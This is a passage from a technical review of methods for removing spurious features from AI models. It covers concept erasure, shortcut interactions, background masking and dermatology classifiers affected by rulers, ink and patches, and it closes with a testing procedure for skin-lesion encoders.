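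| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 20.9% | 38.1% |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | 63.6% | 79.1% |

Erasure can't supply knowledge that an encoder lacks. MiniLM, a much smaller model, went from 0.8% to 3.0% on German and French.

When Fan and colleagues grouped congressional bills and newspaper articles into 21 clusters, the clusters also matched the documents' topics better after erasure, for all ten encoders. LEACE's guarantee covers neither clustering nor nearest-neighbour search, so both had to be tested. The researchers fitted the eraser on the same documents they later searched or clustered. That suits an archive, but the results are weaker evidence for a stream of new documents.

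Fan and colleagues did use new data to test for harm. They took two erasers, one fitted on bills and newspapers and the other on legal summaries, and applied them unchanged to two encoders on legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Average performance did not fall. This result is convincing only if the benchmarks can detect damage, and they did show a sharp drop in performance when the researchers removed principal components instead of using LEACE.

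However, none of the benchmarks required the erased information. A service that uses a linear classifier to send German documents to German-speaking staff would stop working after the edit. Erasing the source did not improve results on a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which LEACE had mixed results on multilingual search, and suspect that matching a short query to a document may benefit less from erasure than matching two documents.

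Search improved most where the unwanted feature dominated the embedding. Across the sets of paired documents, the share of variance along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.79 with the relative improvement in search. Computing that share is an easy way to guess whether erasing a source or language is worth trying.

### Removing random directions as a control

An embedding may have directions that hardly affect any task. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, looked for them in CLIP and in SigLIP, a similar family of models. They averaged the covariance matrices of image and text embeddings and projected out every direction whose variance was below a threshold. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, repeating this 500 times. The table shows how often the right ImageNet class was among the top five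 zero-shot answers.

| Model | Directions removed | Original | Low-variance directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

Removing random directions lowered accuracy more in all six models tested, but the loss was small unless the edit removed a large part of the space. Deleting 14 random directions from CLIP ViT-B/32 lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points, so an edit that removes one direction would probably leave accuracy unchanged even if it were the wrong direction. An unchanged ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that a small edit removed the right direction, and a publisher needs to test on tasks closer to the removed feature.

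The control should also remove about as much variance as the edit. After scaling the total variance to 1, Grzywaczewski and colleagues set the threshold at about $10^{-3.6}$, or 0.00025 per direction. The 164 directions in ViT-L/14 therefore hold at most 4% of the variance, while 164 random ones hold about 21% on average. This gap could explain part of the difference in accuracy. A spurious direction, such as one for background or language, can instead hold far more variance than a typical direction. Random directions would then remove too little variance, so it is better to draw the control from directions with similar variance.

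Calling these directions "noise" may also be too strong. The photos with the largest components in ViT-L/14's noise subspace were mostly placeholders for missing images, which few people need. But when Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, the subspace responded to pictures from Marvel films, most likely because ImageNet is older than the films. A direction can have little variance because its subject is rare in the sample, and some users, such as a film archive, would want to keep that direction.

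### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

Even a successful edit can lower accuracy for some inputs if the model relies on several shortcuts. Li and colleagues named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They used UrbanCars, a set of car photos in which the background and an accompanying object are both spurious features. According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for one labelled shortcut increased reliance on the other. Accuracy improved on photos where both cues were misleading, so a test on that group alone would have missed the increased reliance.

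Alavi explains how this can happen in a linear classifier. Suppose the bird in a photo contributes 2 to the score for the correct class. The background adds 3 if it agrees with the bird and subtracts 3 if it doesn't, and a watermark adds or subtracts 2.5. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

| Photo | No edit | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the bird | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
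| Only the background misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Removing the background raises the worst score from −3.5 to −0.5, but the classifier starts to misclassify photos in which only the watermark is misleading. It gives the watermark the same weight as before, but without the background, nothing outweighs the watermark in these photos. Alavi proves that in this model, which assumes that the cues are independent given the class, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of other groups.

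Experiments on real photos support this. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes, added a watermark to some of them, and trained a standard image network. Randomizing the backgrounds in the training images raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photos with a misleading background. Randomizing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Accuracy changed in the same directions for a CLIP model, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning.

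The losses can be much larger when a model has many shortcuts. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues, then removed its reliance on four of them. On images where only the other four cues could mislead the network, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points.

Alavi's corrections change the training images rather than the embedding. The same arithmetic applies to a projection placed before a fixed linear classifier if the two spurious directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, the projection weakens both cues, and a refitted probe may redistribute its weights differently.

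With eight redundant cues, changing one rarely changes the answer, because the other seven still support the same answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight. The publisher should therefore record scores as well as answers when adding or removing an artifact.

Correcting CLIP for one social bias may similarly worsen another. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used prompts based on 374 words to search FairFace with four CLIP models, one of which its developers had corrected for gender bias. That model had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. It linked "terrorist" even more strongly with Middle Eastern men than the original CLIP did, and "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with white people. The original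 and corrected models have different architectures, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. Comparing the same model before and after the edit would show the correction's own effect.

Tests can cover only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that, in evaluation generally, avoiding a known shortcut doesn't show that a model has switched to meaningful features.

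### Background masking

In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) tested masking image backgrounds on eight datasets to remove misleading context. They clustered CLIP's patch vectors to separate the object from the background, blacked out the background, and ran the encoder again on half of the patches to save computation.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, original | Worst-group accuracy, masked |
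|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking helped on two datasets and hurt on five. Average accuracy over all eight fell from 79.9% to 48.2%. Dropping half the patches was not the main cause on the three datasets where Zawish and Davy also tried masking alone. The results with masking alone were 66.5% on Waterbirds, 39.3% on UrbanCars and 65.2% on CelebA. In CelebA the spurious feature is in the face, so masking can't remove it, and a poor mask may cut away the hair that the classifier needs. A publisher who had tested only Waterbirds and UrbanCars, two of the standard benchmarks for this problem, would have had reason to recommend the method for general use.

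Zawish and Davy propose a way to predict whether masking will help without using labels for the task. They compare how closely the background patches and the object patches match a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird", and expect masking to help if the background matches better. The prediction was right for seven of the eight datasets, counting ImageNet-D, where accuracy was zero with or without masking. Across six CLIP models, it was right in 31 of 48 cases and wrong on MetaShifts every time.

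A more basic problem with the prediction is that the score may mostly restate the user's own judgement about where the spurious feature is. If Zawish and Davy expect a spurious background in a dataset, they define the object as the segment that matches the prompt less well, and they reverse the rule for datasets such as CelebA. As described, this choice of rule nearly fixes the answer in advance. The user's judgement is worth making, but a small labelled test on the new task is a safer basis for deciding whether to mask.

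### Results to report

- Whether one fixed edit served every task or the method computed a new one each time
- Accuracy for every combination of class and known spurious feature, with the number of images in each
- Accuracy on clean inputs, and how many answers the edit corrected and spoiled
- At least one search task and one task that needs the removed feature
- Results for a zero-shot classifier, an existing probe, a refitted probe and a nonlinear classifier
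- The range of results from many random removals, with the number of directions and the share of variance removed

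## Rulers, patches and skin markings in dermatology classifiers

Dermatology is a good case study because researchers have tried most of the known remedies for spurious features on photos of skin lesions. Most of these photos are dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that usually touches the skin. The main public source is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Its ISIC2019 collection has 25,331 photos with eight diagnoses, including melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and melanocytic nevus, the ordinary mole.

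### How the artifacts get into the photos

Doctors measure the lesions that worry them. As Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*, this makes rulers correlate with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. Similarly, surgical ink appears in photos because doctors use it to outline areas of interest.

Coloured patches have the opposite association. These elliptical stickers on the skin, which some papers call band-aids, appear in ISIC2019 only beside ordinary moles. Only about 1.5% of the mole photos in Linhardt and colleagues' training data had one.

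A classifier that relies on rulers or ink will raise false alarms about harmless lesions, while one that relies on patches may miss a melanoma with a patch beside it.

Dark corners come from the dermatoscope's round lens. Their shape differs between devices, so they can reveal which clinic took the photo, and clinics see different mixes of patients.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, marked the pixels that belong to several of these artifacts in ISIC2019:

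| Artifact | Photos | Share of ISIC2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 9,187 | 36.3% |
| Rulers | 3,445 | 13.6% |
| Ink | 621 | 2.5% |

Annotators drew the masks for ink and dark corners by hand, and two or three reviewers checked each set. A neural network produced the masks for rulers and hair, and people corrected them where necessary. Ruler and hair masks share a file, so a mask alone doesn't show which a photo contains. The collection has no masks for coloured patches or reflections. Wegley and colleagues don't break the counts down by diagnosis or test a classifier, so a developer still has to find out how strongly each artifact is associated with each disease.

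### Accurate answers without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how much a classifier could learn from only what surrounds the lesion in a photo. They removed the lesion in stages, first blackening it but keeping its outline, then covering it with a black rectangle, and finally enlarging the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels, or about 70% of the 299 × 299 image. At each stage they trained and tested a network on the altered photos, of which 2,594 came from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

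Even with the largest rectangle, the network's AUROC stayed above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on 100 intact photos. When every image was completely black, the AUROC was 0.5, as expected. Networks trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas followed a similar pattern, so the two collections may share some misleading cues.

The comparison with dermatologists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dermatologists judged different photos. The Atlas contains many textbook examples, and a simple seven-point checklist scores 0.917 on it. The rectangles also left a little information about the lesion, since they were centred on it and were made larger when the lesion didn't fit the standard size.

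A more important limit is that these networks could learn only from the lesion's surroundings. The experiment shows that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but not how much an ordinary classifier uses that information when it can also see the lesion.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried giving a neural network the full photo plus maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network. Adding the maps did not improve its results. A network given only the maps did worse than one given only the skin around the lesion.

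In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) questioned the use of rectangles because a lesion's shape matters for diagnosis. They used masks that preserved the shape, but the resulting classifier did no better than those trained on images without clinically meaningful information.

### The same lesions with and without ink

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University published a test of how ink affects a trained classifier, using photos of the same 130 lesions (23 malignant and 107 benign) with and without ink. Ink sharply reduced the classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly labels benign, and lowered its AUROC. Because each lesion appeared in both sets, differences between the lesions that doctors mark and those they don't can't explain the result. In 2021 the same group reported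 a similar effect for rulers.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, used the Heidelberg photos to test remedies. The original classifier is proprietary, so they trained their own on ISIC photos. To give it the same flaw, they removed photos of ink-marked benign lesions from the training data and duplicated those of ink-marked melanomas about 20 times. They skewed the training data for rulers in the same way, then tested on the plain Heidelberg photos with rulers pasted on.

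Ink lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.902, and rulers lowered it from 0.999 to 0.831. Because these drops came from a badly skewed training set, they don't measure how flawed a typical dermatology classifier is.

AUROC can also understate the harm. Suppose that ink adds 0.3 to a lesion's score and that the classifier reports melanoma above 0.5. A benign lesion with a score of 0.3 then becomes a false alarm at 0.6. But if every photo in the test has ink, the lesions' ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either. A clinic should also check specificity and sensitivity (the share of melanomas that the classifier catches) at the threshold it uses.

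### Cleaning the photos

The remedies differ in what they change and what the developer has to supply:

| Remedy | What changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping or inpainting | The photo | The artifact's location in each photo |
| Synthetic artifacts or backgrounds | The training photos | A realistic way to generate them |
| Penalties on explanations | The weights, through training | Masks of the artifact in training photos |
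| Adversarial unlearning | The weights, through training | An artifact label for each training photo |
| Projection | The activations | Examples with and without the artifact |
| PCA-EGEM | The activations | Clean photos |

Cropping effectively removed the influence of ink in the study by Winkler and colleagues, but they warned that an experienced dermatologist has to do it, since a careless crop can remove important information. Cropping does not help when the ink is on the lesion itself. Cutting away all the surrounding skin is also risky, because that skin may contain useful evidence.

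Inpainting replaces the artifact with colours estimated from nearby pixels. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) compared it with adding synthetic dark corners to the training photos. They trained a network on photos without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 photos that had them, half of which showed melanomas. The table gives results for the 846 photos with the largest corners.

| Training photos | Test photos | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
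|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | Original | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| No corners | Inpainted | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Soft-edged synthetic corners | Original | 39% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Hard-edged synthetic corners | Inpainted | 65% | 62% | 0.71 |

The network trained without corners labelled almost every photo a melanoma. Pewton and colleagues conclude that synthetic corners trained the network to ignore the real ones. For the largest corners, the soft-edged version raised specificity to 80%, but the network then missed 61% of the melanomas, so much of the change was from false positives to missed melanomas. Inpainting gave a better AUROC, and using both methods gave the best result. All three networks were weak, probably in part because Pewton and colleagues trained them from scratch on only 5,512 photos, so the ranking may not hold for a better classifier.

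Fetal ultrasound results suggest that the benefit of cleaning may also be limited to images from the same source as the training data. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) removed text and measurement marks from the training scans. Accuracy on unmarked scans from the same database rose from 85.6% to between 91.7% and 93.8%, depending on the method. Simple ways of filling in the removed areas did about as well as neural networks. On unmarked scans from another country, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

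Attia and Mukherjee replaced the background instead. Their method, CAMEO, estimates where the lesion is from a classifier's heatmaps. It discards heatmaps that change when someone adds a little noise to the photo, and it suppresses rulers, which otherwise attract the heatmap. It then paints realistic skin in one of six tones around the lesion and retrains the classifier on the result.

This kept accuracy about the same and cut the errors caused by changing the background nearly fourfold. Random backgrounds also helped, so the benefit came mainly from breaking the link between background and diagnosis, not from the choice of skin tones. The masks are rough, with an average overlap of 0.42 (shared area divided by combined area) with outlines drawn by dermatologists. At that overlap, a mask entirely inside the lesion would cover only 42% of it, and CAMEO would paint over the rest. CAMEO also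 can't remove ink on the lesion itself.

### Penalties on explanations

A developer who can retrain the network can penalize it for using the artifact. The simplest version, called "right for the right reasons", minimizes

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(m_i\, \frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $m_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ belongs to the artifact and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the prediction $f(x)$ would change with a small change to that pixel, so the penalty is zero if the network is insensitive to the artifact's pixels.

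In *Interpretations are useful* (2020), Rieger and colleagues proposed a variant that replaces the derivative with an importance score from contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a chosen region from that of the rest of the image. One of their cases was coloured patches in skin photos.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* compares penalties with projection on an artificial version of the problem. The researchers added a black ring, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma photos in ISIC2019 and trained a ResNet50. When every test photo had the ring, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, and it labelled 85% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, compared with 2% on clean photos. A vision transformer's accuracy fell similarly, from 81% to 27%.

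All the corrections improved accuracy on photos with the ring. On clean photos, accuracy was 84% with the pixel penalty and 86% with RR-ClArC, which penalizes sensitivity to a concept direction instead of to pixels. It was 82% with P-ClArC, which projects the direction out of every photo's activations. R-ClArC, which projects it out only when a condition holds, kept the full 87% on clean photos. It raised accuracy on photos with the ring from 28% to 60%, but the ring still caused many errors.

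Pixel masks used to take a lot of work to make, and the new ones for ISIC2019 make this kind of penalty easier to try for rulers and ink. It still doesn't suit artifacts that cover the whole photo, such as a colour shift. The penalty also depends on the prediction for a particular task. If a publisher uses it to stop an encoder from relying on ink when diagnosing melanoma, a classifier that someone else trains on that encoder for another disease may still rely on ink.

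### Adversarial unlearning

Adversarial unlearning acts on the embedding during training, so it is closer to concept erasure. A second classifier is trained to predict the artifact from the embedding, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested two established methods of this kind.

The first, Learning Not to Learn, reverses the gradient. When the artifact classifier sends back the change that would make its task easier, the encoder makes the opposite change. The second, Turning a Blind Eye, trains the encoder to make the artifact classifier's output as uncertain as possible. For $n$ possible answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it minimizes

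$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k,$$

which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also combined the second method with gradient reversal. The table shows the AUROC on the Heidelberg lesions, averaged over six training runs.

| Method | Plain, ink test | With ink | Plain, ruler test | With a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
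| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Unlearning reduced the effect of both ink and rulers, with almost no loss of performance on plain photos. The best method differed between the two artifacts, and a performance gap remained in every case. Plain photos of these lesions are very easy to classify, so they are a weak test of whether unlearning does other harm.

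Results were less consistent in a harder test, in which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to remove information about the camera, using the image's dimensions as a stand-in. They tested five kinds of network on five sets of photos. Turning a Blind Eye beat the uncorrected network in 18 of the 25 comparisons, but with ResNet-101 it was worse on all five sets. Learning Not to Learn, the best method for ink, beat the uncorrected network in only 10. A team therefore can't choose a method based on its results with another artifact or network.

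Both methods require retraining the encoder. LEACE also needs artifact labels, but it can edit the embeddings of an encoder already in use.

### PCA-EGEM and coloured patches

PCA-EGEM, which shrinks the directions that vary little in clean images, doesn't require knowledge of the artifact. Linhardt and colleagues tested it on a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on ISIC2019. As in their other experiments, they pruned with 700 clean photos per diagnosis, but here they repeated photos of rare diagnoses to reach that number. They then compared accuracy on ordinary photos with accuracy on copies that all had the same patch.

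PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on photos with patches by more than ten percentage points, and it maintained accuracy on clean photos. Accuracy was still lower on photos with patches, so the patches still caused errors. Retraining the whole network on the clean photos improved accuracy on clean photos but barely changed it on those with patches. Training on a few thousand photos without patches was evidently not enough to undo what the network had learned about patches.

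Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the most dangerous error, labeling a melanoma a mole because of a patch. Half of the images in ISIC2019 show moles, and a patch makes the classifier more likely to label them correctly. In 2022, Nauta and colleagues tested for this error with a VGG16 network trained on photos in which only benign lesions had patches. According to Pewton and colleagues, inserting patches into photos of malignant lesions significantly increased misdiagnosis.

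### Projection and conditional correction

Bareeva and colleagues tested P-ClArC and R-ClArC on three artifacts in ISIC2019: band-aids, skin markings and bright reflections of the lamp. They removed the directions for all three. The table gives accuracy on clean photos and, in brackets, accuracy when every test photo has a reflection pasted onto it.

| When the edit applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
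|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3% (50.1%) | 79.5% (20.1%) | 85.3% (57.9%) |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 61.0% (45.1%) | 63.8% (56.8%) | 51.5% (51.7%) |
| Associated class predicted | 83.3% (59.5%) | 78.2% (47.7%) | 78.6% (65.7%) |
| Artifact detected | 83.0% (46.2%) | 79.2% (27.6%) | 83.5% (59.8%) |
| Both | 83.0% (50.3%) | 79.2% (27.4%) | 84.4% (63.0%) |

P-ClArC lowered scores on clean photos by 16 to 34 points. The edited EfficientNet-B0 had probably stopped detecting melanoma altogether, because its F1 score matches that of a classifier that labels every photo a mole. Such a classifier would be right on about half of the photos, because about half show moles. With an accuracy of 51.5%, its F1 score would be $2 \times 0.515 / 1.515 = 0.68$ for moles and 0 for the other seven diagnoses. The average is 8.5%, the same F1 score that Bareeva and colleagues report for the edited network.

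Requiring both conditions kept accuracy on clean photos within a point of the original in all three networks. It raised accuracy on photos with reflections by only 0.2 points for ResNet18, 7.3 for VGG16 and 5.1 for EfficientNet-B0. Using only the predicted class raised it much more, but lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean photos by almost seven points.

The conditional version's low accuracy on VGG16 seems to come from the detector. If the detector had found every pasted reflection, accuracy should have been close to the 56.8% that P-ClArC reached. The actual accuracy was 27.6%, which would fit a detector that missed about 80% of them. This estimate is rough because P-ClArC always removes three directions, while the conditional version may remove only one. Yet the detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out photos from the dataset, so its accuracy on real reflections was a poor guide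 to its performance on pasted ones.

Some evidence also comes from photos with real artifacts. The reported percentages fit a test set of 56 such photos, so each photo accounts for about 1.8 percentage points. With both conditions, accuracy on these photos stayed at 80.4% for ResNet18, rose from 78.6% to 83.9% for VGG16 (three photos), and fell from 83.9% to 58.9% for EfficientNet-B0 (14 photos). Part of that drop may come from losing a cue that usually pointed to the right diagnosis, and part from damage to useful features. Separating the two would require photos in which the artifact appears beside the kind of lesion it doesn't usually accompany.

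P-ClArC lowers accuracy on clean photos by an amount that depends on what else lies along the removed direction. The drop was much smaller in the black ring experiment, where accuracy fell only to 82%. That experiment removed one direction instead of three, and it used a different network and an artifact that the researchers had designed.

### Reflections and pale skin

Bareeva and colleagues measured how far 500 clean photos extended along the reflection direction in ResNet18. The values varied, whereas they would have been about the same if the direction represented only reflections. Some of the highest values belonged to photos with pale skin or white patches of skin. A lamp's reflection and pale skin are both bright areas with little colour, and the network represents them in overlapping ways. White patches can also matter for the diagnosis.

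P-ClArC sets every photo's value along this direction to the average for clean photos. Suppose, for illustration, the values range from −1 for very dark skin to 1 for very pale skin, and the average is 0.5 because most patients in the data have light skin. The edit then moves photos of the palest skin by 0.5 and photos of the darkest skin by 1.5. It could therefore do the most harm to patients with dark skin, even if its flaw first shows up in photos of pale skin.

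Bareeva and colleagues didn't report accuracy by skin tone, and photos of dark skin may not lie at the far end of this direction. But the possibility that they do is serious enough to test, because average accuracy on most dermoscopic datasets wouldn't reveal the problem. For example, HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 photos that forms part of ISIC2019, consists mostly of light skin.

### From trained classifiers to shared encoders

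In all of these skin experiments, the researchers trained or fine-tuned the network to diagnose lesions. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how an edit would affect a dermatology foundation model, such as MONET, PanDerm or DermFM-Zero, which a hospital could use as a frozen encoder for many tasks.

As with the FunnyBirds artifacts, the overlap between a coloured patch and a diagnosis may be smaller in an encoder trained without the diagnoses. The overlap between reflections and pale skin is more likely to persist, since it probably comes from how the photos look rather than their labels.

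The closest evidence on frozen medical encoders is the chest X-ray test of LEACE by He and colleagues. Rulers and ink may cause the same conflict between erasing the artifact and keeping the diagnosis, because they also accompany the disease. The size of the loss for melanoma would depend on how strong the association is in the team's own data.

### A procedure for a team with a skin-lesion encoder

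1. **Count each artifact by diagnosis.** For ISIC2019, the new masks provide a starting point for rulers, ink and dark corners, but the team will have to label patches and reflections itself. To save time, it can train a CAV on a few dozen examples and inspect the highest-scoring photos first. When the researchers behind *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* did this for rulers, the top 1% of the photos without a ruler label turned out to contain rulers that the annotators had missed.

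2. **Look for artifacts that nobody has listed.** One way is to train a probe and cluster its heatmaps. The layer matters. In the same study, clusters of pixel heatmaps revealed dark rings, which are always in the same place, but not rulers, which can be anywhere. Rulers formed a cluster only when the researchers used the relevance of features in an inner layer. A dermatologist should decide whether an unusual cluster is an artifact or a rare but valid sign of disease.

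3. **Make matched pairs for every diagnosis.** The best pairs are real photos taken before and after a doctor adds ink or a ruler, like those from Heidelberg. Pasted artifacts are a reasonable substitute if they don't cover the lesion. The most important tests are patches beside melanomas and ink beside harmless moles. The team should record the change in each score and the number of decisions that change at the clinic's threshold.

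4. **Estimate the direction and see what else it contains.** Comparing photos with the same diagnosis keeps the disease out of the estimate. The team should then rank clean photos along the direction and compare the averages for each diagnosis and skin tone. If pale and dark skin have clearly different values, as the reflection direction suggests they might, projection will change some patients' embeddings more than others'.

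5. **Try the least invasive remedy first.** If the pairs show little effect, the encoder may not need an edit. If the artifact is easy to separate from the lesion, a new photo without it is safer than any edit. Otherwise the team can compare LEACE, TC-LEACE and a conditional projection on the same pairs, always with a refitted probe as well as the existing one. TC-LEACE makes sense only if the task is fixed and there are enough photos that break the usual pattern, such as harmless moles with ink.

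6. **Compare results before and after the edit for each skin tone and diagnosis.** Doctors usually describe skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (deeply pigmented). Ideally the type should come from the patient's record, since the lighting can make skin look paler or darker in a photo. Sensitivity for melanoma deserves its own figure in every group, because overall accuracy mostly reflects moles.

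The groups are often small. Attia and Mukherjee's test set for dark skin has 100 photos, 50 of them melanomas. If a classifier catches 80% of 50 melanomas, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. Comparing its decisions on the same photos before and after the edit is more sensitive. If the edit causes six new missed melanomas and corrects none, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance is about 3%. Rare diagnoses have the same problem. A team that can't collect more photos should report the counts, not just a percentage.

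7. **Test other clinics and other uses.** Photos from another clinic, taken with a different dermatoscope, will show whether the edit depends on the camera. The team should also include a task that needs the removed feature. A program that estimates a lesion's diameter has to find the ruler, and a surgeon may want to search for photos with ink.
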